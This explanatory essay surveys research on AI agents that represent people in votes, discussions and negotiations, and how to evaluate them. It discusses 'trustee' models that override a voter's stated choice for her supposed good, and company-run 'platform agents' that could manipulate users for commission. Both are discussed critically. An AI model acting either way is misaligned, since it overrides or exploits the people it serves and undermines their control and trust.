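Following a mistaken opinion can do serious harm. If a parent opposes vaccination because of a false rumour, a delegate would vote against it, which could endanger her child and other people's children. A trustee might prevent this, but it would be acting paternalistically by overriding her choice for her own good. She could reasonably object that it should have just shown her the evidence.

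A delegate that votes as the voter would have leaves her no worse off than if she had voted herself, even when that vote is a mistake. A trustee that wrongly overrules her can cause harm that her own vote would have avoided. To justify overruling her, a trustee needs good evidence that she is wrong, and a general estimate of what benefits people like her is weak evidence.

Paternalism wouldn't affect everyone equally, because a company could offer everyone the same trustee and still overrule one party's supporters far more often. When models switched from delegates to trustees in the experiment by Fulay and colleagues, Republican voters' agreement with the models' defaults rose by 43 points, so the switch must have reversed at least roughly that share of their votes. The net change for Democrats was only six points.

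Fulay and colleagues also warn that trustees would concentrate power in the companies that provide the models. When many people use their own judgement, some of their mistakes cancel out, but a widely used model can make the same mistake for everybody. Suppose 45 per cent of voters support more immigration, and a trustee votes for it on behalf of 92 per cent of its users, as the models did on average. If a share s of voters, typical of the whole electorate, hand over their votes, total support will be

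0.45 × (1 − s) + 0.92 × s

This exceeds one half once s reaches about 11 per cent (one voter in nine), so that share of voters could change the result without anyone changing their mind.

Having several companies to choose from would help only if their models judged differently, but on the Swiss referendums the models agreed with one another more than politicians from the same party did. Publishing a model's principles doesn't fully solve the problem either. *AI Governance Grounded in Experimental Economics* points out that the text doesn't show how the system trades those principles off against one another.

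A model can correct some mistakes without judging anyone's interests. Voters who know less about politics tend to choose parties that are further from their own policy positions. In *Hi Gemini, Who Should I Vote For?* (2026), Google's Gemini used real voters' data to recommend parties. For just under 70 per cent of voters, it picked the same party as a standard method that compares voters' positions with experts' descriptions of the parties, giving more weight to the issues each voter cares about. Its advice risked a worse match in just over 10 per cent of cases. The goal here is to match the voter's own positions, and she still casts the vote, so she can ignore bad advice. But this wouldn't help the tenant if the model relied on her position on the lease rule.

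People could also decide for themselves how much judgement to hand over, but they may not choose well. In *Should I State or Should I Show?* (2026), participants could delegate to an AI agent that relied on their stated preferences or to one that had learned from their choices. Among those for whom one agent did better than the other, 56 per cent picked the better one, which was not detectably better than chance. Most picked the agent they expected to do at least as well as the other, but those expectations were often wrong.

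## How can people authorise, correct and judge an AI representative?

Models acted as delegates and trustees for a hundred voters who were fictional and so could not refuse permission, object to a vote or switch to another model. Other researchers have worked with real people, in experiments where an agent argues for a participant and on a public website where agents join discussions while their users are away.

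### Would the group have decided the same thing?

Jarrett, Pîslar and colleagues (2025), in *Language Agents as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making*, judge a representative by what the group ends up deciding. Imagine a discussion that takes place twice, once with the tenant and once with an agent in her place. The agent represents her if the decision is worth the same to her, on average, both times. For one person, their measure amounts to

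gap = max | E[g(ω) if she takes part] − E[g(ω) if her agent takes part] |

where ω is the group's decision, g is how much it is worth to her, and E averages over the element of chance in any discussion. The maximum runs over a set of decision procedures and of possible payoffs, and a perfect representative has a gap of zero.

The size of the gap depends on which voting procedures are tested. Suppose four other residents favour the lease rule, the tenant would vote yes, and her agent votes no. If a majority is enough, the lease rule passes either way, so the gap is zero even though the agent voted against her wishes. If the vote must be unanimous, the agent blocks a rule that her own vote would have let pass, so the gap is no longer zero.

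Jarrett and colleagues contrast this with cloning, where the agent would have to say exactly what she would say in every situation. That standard is stricter than necessary, because an agent can phrase her point differently without changing the result. An agent that is nearly a clone can still represent her poorly, because a small difference early in a discussion may change how others respond, and the errors can build up.

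This definition covers how the tenant would react to other people, which a match with survey answers does not. If a neighbour mentions paying rent on an empty flat and that would have changed her mind, her agent has to change its position too. If nobody mentions it, the agent has to defend the rule, as she would have. An agent that got her a better result than she would have got herself would count as a worse representative than one that repeated her mistakes. The definition therefore still depends on her present views and on how she would currently respond to arguments.

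The test used records of groups of three to five people in the United Kingdom. Members of each group wrote opinions on a political question, criticised a model's draft of a consensus statement, and then read a revised version. Jarrett and colleagues trained models to write the criticisms on behalf of people who were not in the training data. When the models' criticisms replaced one person's, or everyone's, the estimated approval of the revised statement fell little or not at all. Criticisms from models without this training lowered estimated approval significantly.

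However, another model estimated the participants' approval, so nobody asked them whether they felt represented. The model that wrote the statements also tended to ignore unusual criticisms. A tenant who objected because she planned to move might look well represented only because the procedure would have ignored her objection too. Jarrett and colleagues intend their agents for simulations that help design better procedures, and do not recommend them as replacements for people accountable for decisions.

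### Permission and loyalty

An agent with a gap of zero might still have no permission to act. Discussing websites that block AI agents, Pattison, Boulos and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* that someone entitled to use a service should ordinarily be able to use it through an agent she has authorised. The agent needs no rights of its own, because it exercises hers. In return, it should disclose its purpose and whom it acts for, and the website should restrict it only to prevent concrete harms.

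On this account, the tenant can authorise an agent only by giving it a right she holds. She can let it search for flats or answer a landlord's messages, but whether she can let it cast her vote on the lease rule depends on the city. Filling in a housing survey does not give an agent any of her rights.

Permission can also be partial. *One Person, One Bot* (Lavi, 2025) proposes giving every citizen an agent that votes on legislation and letting them decide how much freedom it has and when to step in. The tenant might let such an agent vote on street parking without asking her, but require it to consult her about anything that affects her home.

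She also needs to know who else the agent works for. In *Build Agent Advocates, Not Platform Agents*, Kapoor, Kolt and Lazar (2025) distinguish a representative, such as a lawyer, who acts for one side, from a go-between, such as a matchmaker, who deals with both. They expect most agents to be *platform agents* by default, which companies control and design to serve their own interests. If a lettings website that earns commission from landlords ran the tenant's agent, it could use her fear of eviction to sell her a longer lease. Kapoor and colleagues want developers to build *agent advocates* instead, which would act only for the user and run on the user's device or in an encrypted private cloud.

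Some of their proposals would make it easier to hold agents to account. Each agent would carry credentials that list its abilities and tools and link its actions to a responsible person or company. Independent clearinghouses would monitor dealings between agents and offer recourse when an agent misbehaves.

Dismissing a bad agent may be harder. Kapoor and colleagues point out that people are reluctant to switch because an agent that has learned about someone for years serves them much better than a new one. The tenant would have more power over her agent if she could take its records about her to a competitor, and Kapoor and colleagues suggest that governments explore applying existing data-portability rules to agents.

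They admit that nobody yet knows how to guarantee an agent's loyalty, and that a company that starts out serving its users may later stop doing so. Loyalty also doesn't settle whether an agent should follow her opinions or her interests, so a completely loyal agent could still cast the yes vote it predicts she would cast.

### An agent that takes part while she is away

On the public website Habermolt, which Low, Duys and colleagues (2026) describe in *HABERMOLT*, users can inspect and change what an agent did in their name. It works as follows:

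1. An agent interviews its user and keeps notes about her views, which it uses in every later discussion.
2. At intervals the user chooses, the agent looks through open discussions and joins those where it judges that it knows enough about her.
3. It writes an opinion on her behalf. It may also propose a consensus statement, and it ranks all the proposed statements.
4. A voting method that compares the statements in pairs picks a winner from the agents' rankings.
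5. The user can edit the notes, the opinion or the ranking at any time, or withdraw the opinion, and the website then recalculates the result.

She can also send the agent to a particular discussion, in which case it first interviews her about that topic.

Low and colleagues measured how similar in meaning the opinions in each discussion were, on a scale where 1 is the highest similarity the measure can register. Opinions that agents wrote from their notes alone averaged 0.745. Those written after an interview on the topic averaged 0.649, but there were only 33 of them. In one discussion, 36 of 54 opinions written without the user began with the same words, "Technical safety governance is".

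Opinions from agents with longer notes were slightly *more* like the others (a correlation of 0.15). The pattern suggests that when an agent's notes don't cover an issue, it gives the model's usual answer. An agent could have pages about the tenant's fear of eviction and still write a standard paragraph in favour of secure housing. Similar opinions aren't necessarily wrong, though, since users may agree with each other, and people who ask for an interview may have more distinctive views on that topic.

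The website relies on users to catch such mistakes, but only 8 of the 91 users whose agents ran on Habermolt's own system had ever revised an opinion. The other 83 may have been satisfied, or may never have looked. Habermolt sends each user a weekly email about the action that a model rates as most likely to misrepresent them, but Low and colleagues conclude that corrections need to be easier still.

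Corrections also lose information, because Habermolt can't distinguish a user who thinks her agent made a mistake from one who has changed her mind, although only the first has found a fault in the agent. When a user corrects the notes, future opinions improve, but she has to find and fix similar mistakes in past discussions herself. Habermolt can at least recalculate a result whenever someone objects, which a city can't do once it has counted the votes on the lease rule.

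### Does satisfaction show that an agent served someone well?

The experiment by Anthis and colleagues allows a direct comparison between having an agent and taking part in person. Each of the 746 participants, whom the researchers recruited to reflect the US population, went through three procedures in random order. Each procedure produced a budget on a different AI safety topic:

- *Direct discussion.* The participant discussed the budget with four AI agents playing other people, while another AI agent drafted it.
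- *Agent representative.* An agent asked the participant three questions and then spoke for them in a similar discussion.
- *Single AI.* One model interviewed the participant, read four invented interviews and wrote the budget alone.

People were most satisfied with direct discussion, which they rated 7.6 out of 10 on average, compared with 6.9 for the agent and 6.1 for the single AI. According to the paper's headline figures, agents closed 68 per cent of the gap in satisfaction between the single AI and direct discussion, and 82 per cent of the gap in fairness. The table gives the improvements over the single AI in standard deviations.

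| What participants rated | Agent | Direct discussion | Share of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fairness, after each procedure | 0.25 | 0.30 | 82% |
| Satisfaction, after each procedure | 0.26 | 0.38 | 68% |
| Satisfaction, comparing all three at the end | 0.33 | 0.57 | 58% |
| Satisfaction, during the procedure | 0.08 | 0.20 | 40% |

The share depends heavily on when and how the researchers asked. It also isn't evidence about discussion among humans, because everyone else in the "direct" discussion was an AI. Participants split about evenly when asked to compare having an agent with a discussion among people.

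Participants generally agreed that their agents had represented their opinions accurately. Yet differences in perceived accuracy explained almost none of the gap in satisfaction between having an agent and taking part themselves. Some people complained of having "no agency" or of an agent that let others steamroll it. A more accurate copy of their opinions would probably not have addressed these complaints.

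Such ratings are good evidence about how people experienced a procedure, but weak evidence about their interests. In the satisfaction questionnaire, participants said whether the procedure was pleasant and whether they would recommend it to a friend. The fairness questions covered bias, influence and the accuracy of the information, which participants had little means of checking. Participants were not asked whether the budget would improve their lives, and nobody had to live under it.

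People can also be satisfied with a result that an agent did little to bring about. Anthis and colleagues ran 1,000 discussions in which agents for simulated people wrote rules for groups of AI systems. The simulated people rated how well the rules represented them at 4.65 out of 5, and they gave 3.97 to rules from groups in which they had no agent. Broad statements are easy to approve of. The tenant and her landlord could both endorse "secure and flexible housing" and still disagree about the terms of a lease. Low and colleagues found a similar problem on Habermolt, where the voting method produced the statements that best suited the agents' users, according to two AI judges, but those statements scored only about 2 out of 5 for being specific enough to act on.

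Budgets make trade-offs harder to avoid, because more money for one priority leaves less for another. In 6,000 simulated budget discussions using Google's models, the final budget was 75.0 per cent the same as the one the simulated person wanted. The figure was 68.8 per cent for groups in which that person had no agent. Having an agent therefore increased the match by about six percentage points, and most of the agreement would have existed without one.

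People's instructions to their agents affected the size of that six-point benefit. Each extra ten words per message brought the final budget 0.36 points closer to what the person wanted, and each point less cooperative the agent was told to be, on a ten-point scale, brought it 0.34 points closer. Going from 5-word to 100-word messages would add about 3.4 points, more than half the benefit of having an agent. Stating the person's preferred percentages added 2.5 points. The same factors mattered when the agents ran on models from five companies. A tenant who tells her agent to be brief and polite could lose ground to a landlord who tells his to be long-winded and stubborn.

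Real participants with less cooperative agents were keener to have an agent instead of taking part themselves. A developer guided by user satisfaction might therefore make every agent more stubborn, even though the agents can't all gain influence over the same budget.

### Reflecting first and asking again

One way to improve on a person's first answer is to help her reflect before an agent records it. Blair, Larson and Law (2025), in *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment*, tested this with 21 people who judged whether a character picking apples among other characters' orchards was behaving respectfully. Each participant commented on a few varied examples. A model then guessed which features had mattered to them and suggested others they might consider. Participants responded to these ideas and could revise their comments. Finally, the system asked about the example where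 it was least sure of their judgement, using

U = 1 − |p₁ − p₀|

where p₁ and p₀ are the probabilities it gave to "respectful" and "disrespectful". If these are 0.9 and 0.1, U is 0.2. If they are 0.55 and 0.45, U is 0.9, so the system would ask about that case first.

The system then predicted participants' judgements of new examples. It was right 68 per cent of the time (counting both kinds of judgement equally), compared with 59 per cent for a version without the reflective dialogue. In a second study, nine people decided what a self-driving car should do in dilemmas where somebody would be harmed, and the figures were 65 and 53 per cent. A small neural network trained on 30 of a participant's own decisions did better than either version in that study, at 79 per cent. The system used GPT-3.5, which is now very old.

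Reflection seems to have helped the system predict people's answers, but that doesn't show that reflection improved their judgement. Several participants changed their idea of respect because of features the system had suggested. If a person adopts a criterion that a model proposed, the model's success in predicting her next answer comes partly from having influenced her. A fairer system would record who first raised each consideration, so that others could check whether the system's suggestions all pushed in one direction.

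Asking only about uncertain cases would also fail the tenant. If an agent assigns a 95 per cent probability to her supporting the lease rule, U is 0.1 and the agent would ask her about something else. But she gave her answer without noticing that it conflicted with her plans, and the agent would have to compare the two to catch this.

The other approach is to ask people again after they have had a chance to use the model's response. Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues (2026) built a browser extension for this in *Stayin' Aligned Over Time*. It asks people to rate a chatbot's response right after a conversation about a topic such as travel, shopping or homework. If a related email arrives later, such as a booking confirmation, the extension shows them the conversation and asks them to rate the response again. It stores their browsing history on their own computer and asks permission before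 sharing the part between the two ratings.

Eight people used it for two weeks and rated 71 conversations twice, about 44 hours apart on average. Their trust in the response changed in 40 of these conversations, falling in 32 and rising in 8. One participant had confidently told colleagues about a workplace policy based on ChatGPT's answer, then learned from one of them that the policy no longer applied.

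This method is promising, but the evidence for it is thin. The fall in trust was only just statistically significant (p = 0.045), and the changes in the other four qualities were not significant. Most of the conversations concerned homework, and a related email doesn't prove that anyone acted on the advice. Gebreegziabher and colleagues also can't tell whether people judged better the second time or were influenced by hindsight. Two days would be too short for the tenant, who would discover the drawbacks of a twelve-month lease only after six months.

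### What a fuller evaluation would record

No single study measures everything that matters, but together they suggest what to record besides agreement.

| What to record | How to record it | In the tenant's case |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement | Compare the agent's positions with her stated opinions | Her yes to the lease rule |
| Importance | Ask her in advance which decisions matter most | Her home matters more than street parking |
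| Response to new information | Give her and the agent the same new fact separately, then compare their responses | What each concludes on learning that the lease would outlast her stay |
| Outcomes | Compare the result with what would have happened without the agent | Security until she leaves, and no rent on an empty flat |
| Reasons for departures | Check that the agent explained any departure from her opinion in time for her to reply | It tells her about the conflict before the vote |
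| Corrections | Count what she reviewed and what she changed, and ask whether the agent was wrong or she had changed her mind | She deletes a job plan that she has dropped |
| Later regret | Ask her again once she has lived with the result | She is asked after the vote, after signing a lease and after moving |

Some of this takes little extra work. Anthis and colleagues asked participants how important each topic was to them, and an evaluator could use such ratings to weight agreement, as in the comparison between Schiff and the moderate.

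Corrections need more careful interpretation, because a person may not check every action. Suppose an agent casts 20 votes for the tenant and she changes one, which suggests an error rate of 5 per cent. If she checked only four votes, she found a mistake in a quarter of them, and there could be about four more among the other 16. That estimate assumes she checked a random selection. Habermolt's weekly email picks out the riskiest action, which is a good way to find mistakes but would exaggerate how common they are. An evaluator should therefore also have her review a few actions chosen at random.

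If the tenant would change her answer to no after hearing about the conflict, the model that predicts her yes fails the test of new information. The model that acts on the job plan and the model that asks first both vote no, so an evaluator can tell them apart only by the records of reasons and corrections. Questions take up her time, so an evaluation should also count how often a model interrupts her unnecessarily.

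Outcomes are a better test of how well an agent negotiates than of how well it votes. If the agent negotiates the tenant's lease, the rent and the notice period depend directly on what it does. But one vote will almost never decide a city rule, so she would usually end up with the same rule whether her voting agent was terrible or good. An evaluation of its votes therefore has to rely mainly on what the agent knew, what it told her and whether she could object.

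Luck and influence can also affect regret. The tenant may regret a sensible lease because the new job falls through, or feel no regret because an agent talked her out of leaving. As a safeguard, researchers could randomly assign tenants either to agents that ask before departing from an expressed wish or to agents that simply follow it. They could record the conversations and compare the tenants' leases and regrets a year later.
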